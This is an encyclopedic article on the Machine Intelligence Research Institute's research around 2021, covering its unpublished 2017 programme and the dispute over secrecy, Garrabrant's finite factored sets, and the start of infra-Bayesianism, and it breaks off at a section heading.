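# The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's research in 2021: finite factored sets, infra-Bayesianism and agent foundations

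## MIRI's research at the start of 2021 and the programme it kept unpublished

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins. It originally aimed to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, on the assumption that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Yudkowsky came to think this assumption was wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of making sure a very capable AI system pursues the goals its makers intended. From 2013 its main line of work was agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on what agents, beliefs, goals and decisions are. MIRI thought this research had to be done before anyone could design safe AI.

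Much of MIRI's public research in 2021 belongs to this tradition. Scott Garrabrant followed Cartesian frames, a theory of agency he had published in 2020, with finite factored sets, a theory of variables and time. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel were developing infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for cases where no hypothesis is exactly true. Abram Demski wrote essays on feedback, counterfactuals and inner alignment, the problem of ensuring that a trained system pursues the objective it was trained on. MIRI's largest effort, however, had been a software-heavy programme, begun in 2017, whose technical content it did not publish. In December 2020 MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced that this programme had "largely failed".

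### Agent foundations and embedded agency

Nate Soares (2018) described the goal of MIRI's agent foundations research as "deconfusion", which meant becoming able to think about a topic without constantly talking nonsense by accident. He did so in *2018 Update*, a strategy post that MIRI staff wrote together under his name. MIRI never offered the research as a set of blueprints for AI. Soares used infinity as an example. A ten-year-old who wonders what happens when you subtract infinity from both sides of an equation is confused, and so were the best mathematicians of 1700. A modern student can avoid this confusion because later mathematicians worked out coherent concepts and passed them on. Soares thought people were still confused in this way when they used words like "optimization" or talked of "aiming" an AI at a task.

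One example of what Soares counted as progress is logical induction, a MIRI result on how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or refuted. He was pleased with it because a few years earlier nobody could write down any theory of how to do this. Machine learning engineers do not use logical induction, and Soares did not expect them to.

By 2018 much of this work was called embedded agency. The usual model of an agent places it outside the world it acts on, with one fixed channel for observations and another for actions. This is nearly true of a program that plays Go, because the program can represent the whole board and no move on the board alters the program. But an AI system acting in the real world runs on hardware that is part of its surroundings, and its actions can change that hardware. Soares listed the problems this creates for the usual model.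 No sharp boundary separates the agent from its environment, and the agent is smaller than the environment, so it cannot hold a complete model of it. The agent also has to reason about itself, and its parts may work against each other.

In MIRI's *2018 research plans and predictions* (2018), Garrabrant listed logical uncertainty (the subject of logical induction) and ontological crises among the modelling problems. An ontological crisis occurs when an agent understands its goals in terms of certain things and then learns that the world does not contain them.

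### Newcomb's problem

Others can predict the behaviour of an agent that is part of the world, and this causes problems for theories of rational choice. The standard example is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A player faces a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. Beforehand, a predictor with an excellent record has forecast the choice. If it expected the player to take only the opaque box, it put $1,000,000 in that box; otherwise, it left the box empty. The player knows these rules, and the contents can no longer change.

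| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Player takes the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Player takes both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they would cause, and taking the second box cannot empty the first. If *q* is the player's probability that the million is already there, taking only the first box is worth *q* × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is worth $1,000 more whatever *q* is, so a follower of this theory takes both.

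Evidential decision theory ranks acts by how good an outcome a person should expect on learning that they did them. Suppose the predictor is right with probability *p*, whichever choice the player makes. A player who learns "I took one box" should expect *p* × $1,000,000. A player who learns "I took both" should expect (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000 + $1,000. The first amount is larger whenever *p* exceeds 0.5005. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, the amounts are $990,000 and $11,000, so a follower of this theory takes one box.

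Two-boxers reply that the predictor rewards irrational people, each of whom still passed up $1,000. MIRI's researchers mostly sided with the one-boxers, but they did not adopt evidential decision theory, which can treat a symptom as a reason to act. On a simple reading of that theory, someone who learns that a harmless habit is common among people with a certain disease should avoid the habit. The researchers built alternatives, including functional decision theory, in which an agent asks which output of its own decision procedure would have the best results, given that an accurate predictor has in effect already run the same procedure. This case is more realistic for software than for people, since anyone with a copy of a program can run it in advance.

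Both MIRI staff and research associates did this work. Garrabrant, Demski, Soares and Yudkowsky were on staff. The associates, who were affiliated with MIRI but not on its staff, included Stuart Armstrong, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, and Kosoy. MIRI's decisions about its staff therefore did not determine what the associates would do next.

### The turn of 2017

MIRI called 2017 a "big transitional year", in which it took on projects that relied much more on hands-on programming. The new research directions came from separate ideas of Yudkowsky, Soares and Benya Fallenstein, who had begun a predecessor of the work around 2015. Part of the appeal was that Soares believed good engineers from many backgrounds could push the new work forward, whereas agent foundations needed a rare sort of mathematician. MIRI also had more money than before. It hired accordingly and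 expected its research team to reach 20 people in early 2020.

Behind the programme lay a judgement about machine learning. Engineers make modern AI systems by gradient descent, which adjusts a very large set of numbers step by step until the system does well on its training task. Soares expected systems made in this way to be too opaque to align, and he worried that they would acquire aims of their own in training. Evolution was his precedent: it selected for the spreading of genes, and it produced people who like ice cream and use birth control. Soares gave the new directions three aims, which MIRI quoted again when it reported on them in 2020:

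- new low-level foundations for optimization, designed from the start to be transparent and alignable, as an alternative to gradient descent;
- parts of cognition that people could understand as cognition, without a return to the hand-written symbols and rules of early AI;
- experiments on alignment problems deeper than any that researchers had yet put into a computational environment.

The first was by far the most ambitious. Soares wanted its optimizers to be broadly applicable in the way that gradient descent is. He did not aim to beat machine learning on speed or cost, and he conceded that the optimizers would not be recognizing pictures of cats any time soon. Much of the code was in Haskell, a language popular with mathematically minded programmers, and the researchers often thought about it in terms of type theory, a branch of logic that classifies the objects a program handles. The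 public description gives little more detail. Soares acknowledged that the case for the work rested on abstract arguments with only weak support from demonstrations. He also wrote that nobody involved expected the research to end soon.

### Nondisclosed by default

In the same post, MIRI announced that most of its results would from then on be "nondisclosed-by-default". They would stay inside MIRI unless someone explicitly decided to release them, usually because of a specific expected benefit for safety.

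Part of Soares's argument was that publishing the research could be dangerous. He thought it might turn out like interval arithmetic, which computes with upper and lower bounds to keep track of rounding errors. This makes calculations more trustworthy without speeding them up, so a similar discovery would be safe to publish. Or it might turn out like probability theory, which cannot classify a picture by itself but was central to the discovery of machine learning. An insight like that could help people build powerful AI before anyone could align it, and Soares thought it very hard to tell in advance which kind one had.

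The other part of the case for secrecy was speed, which seems to have mattered at least as much. Researchers held back from ideas they feared might be dangerous, and said they thought more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. Secrecy also saved them the work of writing for outsiders, who Soares thought gained little from half-finished ideas. He acknowledged that MIRI would find it harder to recruit, to get criticism from visitors and to show donors what they were paying for, and that researchers elsewhere would lose ideas they could have used. He still expected a significant net gain in speed.

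### The update of December 2020

In December 2019 Soares still reported steady progress, along with disappointment at the lack of concrete results. A year later, in a strategy update by MIRI's chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon (MIRI, 2020), Soares said the project had largely failed, meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer believed in it enough to keep their main efforts there. He did not know whether MIRI had carried out the work badly, the domain was too hard, or the underlying theory was flawed.

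This result did not refute the theory, and Soares and others still had some hope for it. The work stopped partly because it was going too slowly, given how soon they thought artificial general intelligence (AI with broadly human abilities or better) might arrive. Even after this failure, MIRI's leaders remained pessimistic about most alignment proposals they had seen and doubted that their next plan would resemble anything popular elsewhere.

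Some of the programme's staff were leaving, some were trying to rescue the work, and some had moved to other experiments. MIRI did not name them or say how many were in each group. It was considering hosting a varied set of approaches to alignment, committing to one entirely new approach if it found a good enough one, and reusing insights from the 2017 programme in a different form in later plans. It thought these options were compatible.

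MIRI was not short of money. It expected its 2020 spending to come to slightly more than $7.4 million. This was above an earlier estimate of $6.8 million, mostly because MIRI had moved staff out of the city and taken other precautions during the pandemic. It forecast spending between $6 million and $7.5 million in 2021. In May 2021 it announced its largest donation to date in *Our all-time largest donation, and major crypto support from Vitalik Buterin* (2021). An anonymous cryptocurrency investor had given tokens that MIRI sold for about $15.6 million, on terms that let it spend $2.5 million a year for four years and the rest in 2025. That November, MIRI (2021) said it would not hold a formal fundraiser.

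MIRI told its newsletter subscribers that it was scaling back the research described in Soares's 2018 post. Soares had written that work on embedded agency would continue in parallel with that research, and it did. In the December strategy update, Bourgon named Cartesian frames and infra-Bayesianism as the most interesting public work of the year. Some readers still took the update to mean that MIRI was abandoning agent foundations. The mistake is understandable, because Soares had described the new directions as an attack on the same sort of problem from new angles.

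Alongside the list of public work, he warned that such work was generally "unrepresentative of our research as a whole". Anyone who judges MIRI in these years by finite factored sets, infra-Bayesianism and Demski's essays is therefore judging only the research it chose to make public.

### What came out in 2021

MIRI continued to publish that part of its research. MIRI's *August 2021 Newsletter* (2021) opened with the news that Garrabrant had debated the alignment researcher Rohin Shah on whether the first general AI systems should avoid modelling humans, and had proved the fundamental theorem of his new theory. Late in the year, in a project far removed from replacing gradient descent, MIRI also offered a bounty for transcripts of text adventure games in which the game master writes out every thought behind the story. The transcripts were meant as training data for more interpretable language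 models.

Most of the 2017 programme's engineers had left by the end of 2021. The rescue attempts did not stop at once, since MIRI later mentioned smaller-scale support for the programme in both 2021 and 2022, but it has not disclosed what they involved. As far as is publicly known, it has never released the programme's code, its theory or an account of where it broke down. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which of Soares's three possible causes was the real one, and another group trying the same idea could not learn from MIRI's mistakes.

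In the discussion under *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, described a "research push of 2020/2021" as an ambitious, many-person project on a speculative idea. The employee thought it had been the right bet but had produced "(essentially) nothing". The remark may refer to a successor to the 2017 programme, since the dates fit the end of that programme only loosely.

MIRI's headcount also fell. In early 2020 its research team alone was growing towards 20 people. By the end of 2022 the whole organisation had 11 people on its payroll, according to a 2024 account by the forum writer Roko.

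### The dispute over secrecy

In October 2021 the former MIRI researcher Jessica Taylor (2021) published *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, about her years at MIRI from 2015 to 2017 and about the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a closely connected training organisation. She wrote that MIRI became very secretive about research as its leaders came to expect human-level AI sooner, and that many colleagues worked on secret projects about which she learned almost nothing. She and others were told not even to ask one another what they were working on, because an honest answer might reveal that a secret project existed. They were to talk instead to an executive, who could connect people with similar projects. Taylor also reported pressure not to publish a blog post estimating when human-level AI would arrive, with the argument that open discussion would bring the date closer.

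This is hard to reconcile with Soares's argument for the policy. He had argued that keeping research from outsiders would let staff share ideas more freely with each other, since they could worry about publication later. According to Taylor, there was secrecy between colleagues as well. But she left in 2017, before MIRI announced the policy, so she could not report how it worked in 2020 or 2021.

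Soares replied that he thought Taylor was truthfully reporting her experience as she remembered it, but that he felt misunderstood on several specifics. He corrected at length her description of a plan for using advanced AI, which made the plan sound more settled and more centred on MIRI than he had meant. He did not contest the rule against asking. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander objected to the post's explanation of mental health crises in the circle around MIRI, and Taylor answered him that December in *Occupational Infohazards* (2021).

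Abram Demski, who worked at MIRI throughout the period, challenged the policy more directly in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024). He accepted that some work, chiefly on dangerous AI capabilities, should be kept secret. But secretive research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and his impression was that this slows it down significantly, "contrary to some views at MIRI". He also found it hard to see how the secret work would help anyone, because it was never clear to him what was supposed to happen if MIRI came up with something good enough.

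So the two sides disagree about speed, which Soares had made a main argument for the policy. Neither side has much evidence. Soares relied on reports from researchers fresh from closed retreats, and Demski on an impression formed over years. The failure of the 2017 programme doesn't settle the disagreement, because an idea that was wrong from the start would have failed in public too, though perhaps sooner and with more people learning from it. Soares's 2018 forecast of the policy's drawbacks held up well, as donors did find MIRI hard to assess. A reader commenting on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* was still asking for a list of outputs, budgets and hours worked, with only the dangerous details left out. The employee replied that fear of speeding up AI was not the main reason such lists did not exist. According to the employee, MIRI wanted the freedom to try odd projects without justifying each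 one, and looked for donors who were content with that.

### The end of the in-house team

In January 2024 Bourgon, by then chief executive, published MIRI's next strategy update. He wrote that alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. Instead of adopting a new research plan, MIRI would put policy and communications first, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. He said that in 2021 and 2022 MIRI had looked for more promising plans, talked with others in the field, and supported both agent foundations and the 2017 programme on a smaller scale. Agent foundations had therefore escaped the 2020 cut but had not become MIRI's main research programme. A colleague disagreed in the same update, arguing that in the longer run research was what MIRI did best.

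The agent foundations team lasted until the end of June 2024. MIRI (2024) explained that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had grown steadily more pessimistic that such work could yield significant results in the time left. MIRI's leaders considered giving the team a new focus, or keeping it as an independent group that was legally part of MIRI but had its own restricted funding, and decided against both. A reader commenting under *MIRI's June 2024 Newsletter* (2024) found this odd, because the point of a pause in AI development is to use the time, and working on the problems that must be solved before anyone resumes seemed the obvious way to use it.

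Garrabrant and his colleagues left to continue as independent researchers. Demski wrote that August that he had been out of a job for a little over a month, had not yet secured funding and had opened an account for small monthly donations. He planned to continue working on agent foundations, especially the question of when an agent that can modify itself will preserve its safety-relevant properties. He treated this as a case of the broader question of when one intelligence can trust another. He also hoped to do more of his work publicly, including by holding his research calls as public discussions.

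## Finite factored sets: Scott Garrabrant's theory of variables and time

A finite factored set is a finite set of possible worlds together with a list of basic questions, chosen so that each combination of answers picks out exactly one world. Scott Garrabrant introduced the idea in 2021 as an alternative to causal graphs, the standard tool for inferring causes from statistical data. In his theory, a variable is any question one could ask about the worlds. Variable X comes before variable Y if Y depends on every basic question that X depends on. Garrabrant wanted the theory mainly for his work on embedded agency.

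### The complaint about causal graphs

The computer scientist Judea Pearl showed how to infer causes from correlations in some cases. His method starts with a collection of variables and the probability of each combination of their values. It then searches for graphs, made of arrows that never form a loop, that would explain which variables are independent of which. When an arrow points the same way in every graph that fits, that arrow gives a direction of causation. Garrabrant, in his 2021 talk *Finite Factored Sets*, called Pearl's approach "the best thing to happen to our understanding of time since Einstein".

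Garrabrant also thought Pearl's method of inference was cheating a little. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets* (2021), he pointed out that somebody has to choose the variables before the method can start, and that the results depend quite a bit on this choice. A doctor who has misidentified a symptom, for example, will look for causes among the wrong variables. One could try to avoid the choice by considering every variable that can be defined on the set of possible worlds, but many of these are deterministic functions of one another, and Pearl's method works badly with such variables.

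Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) later made this difficulty precise in *Factored Space Models*. Their example has a set of measurements, their mean, and a third variable equal to the mean plus random noise. If you know the mean, learning the individual measurements doesn't help you predict the noisy variable, and if you know the measurements, learning the mean doesn't help either. No causal graph can represent all the independences correctly, because any graph that captured both of these would also make the noisy variable independent of the measurements and the mean together, which is false. The same problem arises in a model that includes both the temperature of a gas and the energies of its particles, because the energies determine the temperature.

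### Cartesian frames

Garrabrant arrived at factored sets through his 2020 theory of Cartesian frames. A Cartesian frame consists of an agent's options, its environment's options, and a function that gives the resulting world for each pair of options. The theory was an attempt to derive notions, such as time, that other theories take as basic.

In Filan's interview *9 - Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant* (2021), Garrabrant explained what he found unsatisfying about Cartesian frames. They simply assumed that one could change the agent's option while leaving the environment's alone, and the reverse. He wanted to know what makes the two separate in this way, and the answer grew into the notion of orthogonality described below. A factored set with two factors is in effect a Cartesian frame without the labels that distinguish the agent from the environment. Garrabrant thought the new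 theory captured time in a meaningful way and that Cartesian frames mostly did not.

### Partitions and factorizations

A partition divides a set into non-empty parts that don't overlap and together cover the whole set. It serves as a variable, or as a question with one answer for each element. For the set {0, 1, 2, 3}, the question "small or large?" corresponds to the partition with parts {0, 1} and {2, 3}.

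A factorization is a set of nontrivial partitions (partitions with more than one part) that meets one condition: for each way of choosing one part from each partition, exactly one element lies in all the chosen parts. Garrabrant calls the partitions in a factorization its factors. The set {0, 1, 2, 3} has four factorizations:

- {{0}, {1}, {2}, {3}} alone, which asks directly which number it is;
- {{0, 1}, {2, 3}} with {{0, 2}, {1, 3}}, or "small or large?" with "even or odd?";
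- {{0, 1}, {2, 3}} with {{0, 3}, {1, 2}}, or "small or large?" with "outer or inner?";
- {{0, 2}, {1, 3}} with {{0, 3}, {1, 2}}, or "even or odd?" with "outer or inner?".

Using all three two-part questions at once does not work, since no number is small, even and inner.

The sizes of the factors must multiply to the size of the set, so a set with a prime number of elements has only one factorization, which has a single factor. A set of six elements has 61 factorizations: the single-factor one and 60 that combine a two-part with a three-part partition. A set of eight has 1,681. Garrabrant, who trained in combinatorics, was surprised to find the sequence of these counts missing from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences, which held more than 300,000 others. The corresponding sequence for partitions is number 110 there. He added the sequence for factorizations in April 2021.

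### History, orthogonality and time

A finite factored set is a pair (*S*, *B*), where *S* is a finite set and *B* is a factorization of it. Three definitions build on this:

- The history of a variable *X*, written *h*(*X*), is the smallest set of factors whose values fix the value of *X*.
- *X* and *Y* are orthogonal if *h*(*X*) and *h*(*Y*) share no factor.
- *X* is before *Y* if *h*(*X*) is contained in *h*(*Y*), and strictly before *Y* if *h*(*Y*) also contains a factor that *h*(*X*) lacks.

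In the finite case, there is always a smallest set of factors that is enough to work out *X*, because if two sets are each enough, the factors they share are enough too.

Garrabrant's example in the talk was the Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die at each step by a fixed rule that depends only on a cell and its eight neighbours. The starting board determines everything that follows, so the questions "was this cell alive at the start?", one for each cell, factorize the set of all possible runs. A cell's state after one step has a history of nine starting cells, and its state after two steps has a history of 25. The states of two later cells are orthogonal if their histories do not overlap. Garrabrant compared these histories to the past light cones of physics, the regions of spacetime from which an event can be influenced.

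The theory has a counterpart for each main notion in Pearl's:

| Causal graphs | Finite factored sets |
|---|---|
| A given collection of variables | All partitions of a given set |
| A graph of arrows without loops | A factored set |
| A path of arrows from *X* to *Y* | *X* is before *Y* |
| *X* and *Y* have no common ancestor | *X* and *Y* are orthogonal |
| d-separation | Conditional orthogonality |

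d-separation is Pearl's rule for reading off a graph which variables must be independent once the values of certain others are known.

### The fundamental theorem

Conditional orthogonality is harder to define than orthogonality, because learning a fact can make separate factors dependent on each other. Suppose the factors are two coin flips, and you learn that both coins landed the same way. The result of the first flip now determines the result of the second, so the history of the first flip, given this fact, has to include both factors.

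Garrabrant therefore defines the history of *X* given an event as the smallest set of factors that meets two requirements. First, among the worlds where the event holds, the factors in the set must determine *X*. Second, any values the event allows for those factors must be able to occur, within the event, with any values it allows for the remaining factors. *X* and *Y* are orthogonal given a third variable *Z* if, for each value of *Z*, their histories given that value share no factor.

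This definition is hard to motivate directly, and Garrabrant justified it by what it leads to. A probability distribution on a factored set is one that treats the factors as independent: the probability of each world is the product of the probabilities of the parts it lies in, one from each factor. The fundamental theorem of finite factored sets then reads as follows. Let *X*, *Y* and *Z* be partitions of *S*. *X* is orthogonal to *Y* given *Z* if and only if, for every probability distribution *P* on the factored set and all parts *x*, *y* and *z* of *X*, *Y* and *Z*,

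*P*(*x* ∩ *z*) · *P*(*y* ∩ *z*) = *P*(*x* ∩ *y* ∩ *z*) · *P*(*z*).

The equation is the usual condition for *x* and *y* to be independent given *z*, written so that it still makes sense when *z* has probability zero. To prove the theorem, Garrabrant assigned a polynomial to each subset of *S*. If the equation holds for all distributions, it holds between the polynomials themselves, and their irreducible factors show which histories overlap.

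### Inferring order from two bits

The theorem makes it possible to infer time from probabilities. Take two bits, *X* and *Y*. Suppose that *X* is 1 with probability 0.3, and that the bits differ with probability 0.2, independently of *X*. The joint probabilities are:

| | *Y* = 0 | *Y* = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| *X* = 0 | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| *X* = 1 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

*X* and *Y* are dependent, but Pearl's method cannot determine which came first. The data fit an arrow from *X* to *Y*, an arrow from *Y* to *X*, or a third variable that influences both.

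Garrabrant considers another variable, *V*, which is whether the bits match. They match with probability 0.80 and differ with probability 0.20. *X* is 1 with probability 0.24 / 0.80 = 0.3 when they match and 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.3 when they differ, so *X* is independent of *V*. *Y* is not independent of *V*, because it is 1 with probability 0.3 when the bits match and 0.7 when they differ.

Now treat the independence of *X* and *V* as orthogonality. The order follows in four steps:

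1. *X* and *V* are orthogonal, so *h*(*X*) and *h*(*V*) share no factor.
2. Anyone who knows *Y* and *V* can work out *X*, so every factor in *h*(*X*) is in *h*(*Y*) or *h*(*V*). None is in *h*(*V*), so all of them are in *h*(*Y*), and *X* is before *Y*.
3. Anyone who knows *X* and *Y* can work out *V*, so every factor in *h*(*V*) is in *h*(*X*) or *h*(*Y*). None is in *h*(*X*), so all of them are in *h*(*Y*).
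4. *V* can take either value, so *h*(*V*) contains at least one factor. That factor is in *h*(*Y*) and not in *h*(*X*), so *X* is strictly before *Y*.

Garrabrant allows for a larger set of hidden worlds behind the four visible outcomes, with a function that sends each hidden world to the outcome an observer would see. The conclusion holds for every factored set that could underlie the data in this way.

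Garrabrant applied the same reasoning to a puzzle about concepts that the philosopher Nelson Goodman published in 1955. If a symbol is either 0 or 1 and either blue or green, one can call it "grue" when it is a green 0 or a blue 1, and "bleen" when it is a blue 0 or a green 1. One can define colour from number and grueness just as easily as grueness from number and colour, so the definitions alone do not show which concept is more basic, even though grue and bleen seem like perverse categories.

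If number and colour are independent, the data show that grueness is the derived concept. Let *X* be the number and let *Y* be 1 when the symbol is grue. The two bits then differ exactly when the symbol is green, and the table above describes a symbol that is 1 with probability 0.3 and green with probability 0.2. The theory places number strictly before grueness, and by the same argument it places colour before grueness too. Garrabrant took this as a sign that the theory could help to identify good concepts as well as temporal order. However, the result depends on how the symbols are generated. If a machine chose number and grueness independently, colour would be the derived concept.

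### Whether "before" means before

In the comments on *Finite Factored Sets*, a commenter, cousin_it, questioned whether Garrabrant's "before" relation had much to do with time or causation. In cousin_it's example, Alice knows the contents of three envelopes, and Bob knows the contents of ten, including Alice's three. They may have looked separately, Alice may have looked first and told Bob, or Bob may have opened all ten and then told Alice about three. Alice's knowledge is strictly before Bob's in Garrabrant's sense in every case, even the last, where Bob learned first and caused Alice to know.

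Garrabrant partly agreed, and said this was one reason he spoke of time rather than causality. He held that a variable is nothing more than its information content, and that the contents of three envelopes do come before the contents of ten. He thought this was the deepest difference between his theory and Pearl's, in which two variables with the same information can have different places in the graph.

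When cousin_it asked what a scientist could then conclude from learning that *X* is before *Y*, Garrabrant replied: "I don't have a great answer, which isn't a great sign." He did offer some consequences. An observer is more likely to know *X* without *Y* than *Y* without *X*, because ordinary ways of learning *Y* tend to reveal enough to settle *X*. Anything orthogonal to *Y*, and so useless for learning about *Y*, is also useless for learning about *X*. These are real conclusions about what one can learn from what, but the envelope example shows that inferring the order in which things happened takes a further argument.

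What counts as "before" also depends on the choice of factorization, and Garrabrant conceded that the set of runs of the Game of Life has an enormous number of factorizations. Probabilities can single one out. If the starting cells are independent and their probabilities are not special, the cells at later steps will generally be dependent on one another, which distinguishes the start from later steps.

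### Coincidences and general position

The fundamental theorem concerns every distribution on a factored set, but an observer has only one. To infer orthogonality from an observed independence, Garrabrant has to assume that the distribution is in "general position", meaning that the independence is not a numerical coincidence. Pearl's method needs a similar assumption.

The theory fails when probabilities are exactly 1/2. If *X* and *Y* are each 1 with probability 1/2, then *X* is independent of whether they match, however strongly the two are related. As cousin_it pointed out, this is true of "is this person above median height?" and "is this person above median age?", and nobody would conclude that height comes before age. *Y* is also independent of whether they match, and no factored set can satisfy both independences unless it is certain whether *X* and *Y* match. Finding that the theory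 does not apply therefore requires checking all the independences, because checking only one leads to a false conclusion.

Garrabrant's answer was to avoid probabilities of 1/2 in this framework. But they are common in practice, because people often assign equal probability to two outcomes when they have no reason to favour either. Daniel Filan added that computers can only assign computable probabilities, which are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible ones. Garrabrant suggested adding rules to a factored set for which factors or values one may swap. He did not expect the fundamental theorem to carry over unchanged.

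Another of cousin_it's examples shows how narrow the two-bit inference is. Whether someone has a car on Monday is settled before whether they have one on Tuesday. But if people without cars get them more often than people with cars lose them, having a car on Monday is not independent of whether the two days match, and the method cannot identify the order. It works on two bits only when the later bit is a copy of the earlier one with the same error rate for 0s and 1s. Garrabrant replied that he had never claimed that the order always produces the independence, only that the independence implies the order.

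### How new the idea was

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano offered a simpler way to understand the theory. A causal graph can be described as a set of independent noise variables, one for each node, with each node a deterministic function of its own noise and its parents. Factored sets keep the independent noise variables but drop the graph, and let the observations be any deterministic functions of the noise. Christiano thought the emphasis on factoring sets rather than listing variables was "basically a red herring". Garrabrant found the restatement helpful and admitted that his surprise about the missing number sequence had influenced how he presented the theory. He still thought graphs were of no use when working within it.

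He also wasn't the first to infer a direction from two variables by looking at functions of them. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge an earlier method of causal discovery that did this for two binary variables. A commenter on the talk also pointed to a technique for numerical variables, which fits a line that predicts *Y* from *X*. If the errors are independent of *X*, then *Y* is probably downstream. Garrabrant's definitions and theorem supply a general account of such independences for any number of variables, which the earlier binary method lacked.

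### Successors

Garrabrant left open whether a computer could always decide if one variable must come before another, given a list of orthogonality facts. One can always add hidden detail to a factored set, so infinitely many factored sets fit any consistent list, and a program that checked them one at a time would never finish. Matthias Mayer has since proved that the problem is decidable.

The theory also did not cover infinite sets. For infinite strings of 0s and 1s, with one factor for each position, there is no smallest set of factors that determines whether a string has finitely many 1s, since one can always ignore a few more digits at the beginning. The fundamental theorem fails as well. If the digits are independent, either the string of all 0s or the string of all 1s has probability zero. "Is it all 0s?" and "is it all 1s?" are therefore independent in every such distribution, although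 each depends on every digit.

Alexander Appel worked out a version for countably many factors. Mayer (2025), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*, allowed any number of factors and continuous variables. He fixes a reference distribution and compares it only with distributions that assign probability zero to the same events. Questions whose answer is practically certain then count as constants, which resolves the problem in the all-0s example. The history of a variable given *Z* becomes a set of factors that can vary with the outcome, and Mayer proved the fundamental theorem in this setting. Garrabrant had hoped that an infinite version could describe continuous time and perhaps give a new view of physics. Mayer's theory does not yet cover processes that change continuously, because their probabilities at different moments constrain one another.

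*Factored Space Models* restated the finite theory in terms closer to Christiano's, starting from independent background variables, and renamed orthogonality "structural independence". Garrabrant and colleagues also showed how to turn any of Pearl's causal graphs into a factored space. Each node gets one factor for every combination of values its parents can take. For the variables in the graph, structural independence then agrees exactly with d-separation, and "before" agrees with "is an ancestor of". Some factored spaces can't be turned into causal graphs, so factored spaces can describe strictly more than graphs can.

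### Agents and real data

Garrabrant said in 2021 that he hoped to use factored sets wherever theorists of agency draw causal graphs, and that inference from data was not his main interest. An agent's prediction of what will happen influences its decision, and the decision influences what happens. If one variable in a causal graph stands for both the prediction and the outcome, the arrows form a loop. In a factored set, a coarse version of a variable is never later than the detailed one. One can therefore treat the prediction as a coarse version of the outcome and place it before the decision, with the full outcome after. Filan objected that a prediction can be wrong, in which case it is not a function of the outcome. Garrabrant answered that a simplified model may still treat it as one.

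His paper also defines when an agent observes an event. The agent's choice must be orthogonal to whether the event happens, and in worlds where it does not happen, the choice must be orthogonal to everything the agent cares about. The agent can then safely act as if the event has happened. In a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, the agent sees the million dollars but does not observe it in this sense, because whether the money is there depends on the choice. In another puzzle, counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks for money if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor pays a reward, but only to an agent that would have paid on tails. An agent that sees the coin land tails does not observe this under the definition either, because its choice affects what it gets on heads.

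These definitions show that the language can express distinctions that matter in decision theory, but they do not specify what an agent should choose. Garrabrant told Filan that he felt somewhat more confused about how to define an agent than before. He had thought of agency as a kind of time travel, in which the future affects the past through the agent's predictions, and his new account of time left less room for that idea. He also said that he still pictured graphs when he worked on a harder example.

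Mayer gives a toy example of causal discovery from data. If a numerical variable X is independent of X + Y, and this is not a coincidence, then X is a cause of Y. He expects more such results but leaves them to future work. *Factored Space Models* mentions neural network interpretability as a possible application but does not develop it.

The inference is hard to use in practice because it needs exact independence. No finite sample can establish that, and high-level variables such as income and health share so many influences that exact independence between them would be surprising. Garrabrant said that the method makes most sense for a trial that can be repeated an enormous number of times. He suggested that inference might be possible without independences, since a small number of factors can produce only some of the possible distributions, but he did not work out a method. In the two-bit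 example, if the bits differed with probability 0.20 when *X* is 0 and 0.21 when *X* is 1, *X* would no longer be independent of whether the bits match, and the proof that *X* comes first would fail at its first step.

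## Infra-Bayesianism: Vanessa Kosoy's theory of learning when no hypothesis is exactly true

Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how an agent should learn and make choices when the world is too complicated for any of its hypotheses to describe exactly. Vanessa Kosoy, then a MIRI research associate, came up with almost all of the ideas. Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, filled in the proofs and wrote them up. They published the foundations in August 2020 and extended the theory in 2021. Like Garrabrant, they wanted a theory that would also work for an agent that is part of the world it reasons about.

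### Realizability

A Bayesian learner gives each of its hypotheses a prior probability and then shifts probability towards the ones that predict well. The usual guarantees that its predictions will converge to what actually happens assume realizability, which means that the true environment is one of the hypotheses. Without realizability, mathematicians can prove little unless they assume that the world settles into a steady statistical pattern.

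Kosoy gave Filan two reasons why an agent can't have an exact model of a world that includes itself. If someone told the agent what it was about to do, it could do the opposite, so no prediction the agent has access to is guaranteed to come true. The agent also has to compute with all of its hypotheses, so each one must require less computation than the agent itself, but an exact hypothesis about a world containing the agent would require at least as much. Two equally powerful agents that try to predict each other face the same difficulty, even if each is cleanly separated from its surroundings.

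A Bayesian whose hypotheses are all false can be wrong even about things it could have learned. Suppose a machine emits bits in pairs. The first bit of each pair is 1 with probability 0.6. The second bits follow a rule too complicated for the agent, and about a third of them are 1s. The agent has two hypotheses, both of which treat every bit as a separate coin toss. Under hypothesis A, the chance of a 1 is 0.6 for first bits and 0.5 for second bits. Under hypothesis B, the chances are 0.5 and 0.4. A is exactly right about the first bits, but B fits the whole sequence better because it is much closer on the second bits. The agent therefore becomes nearly certain of B, including its false claim that half of the first bits are 1s. Kosoy described this kind of failure to Filan (2022) in *14 - Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

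### Credal sets and the worst case

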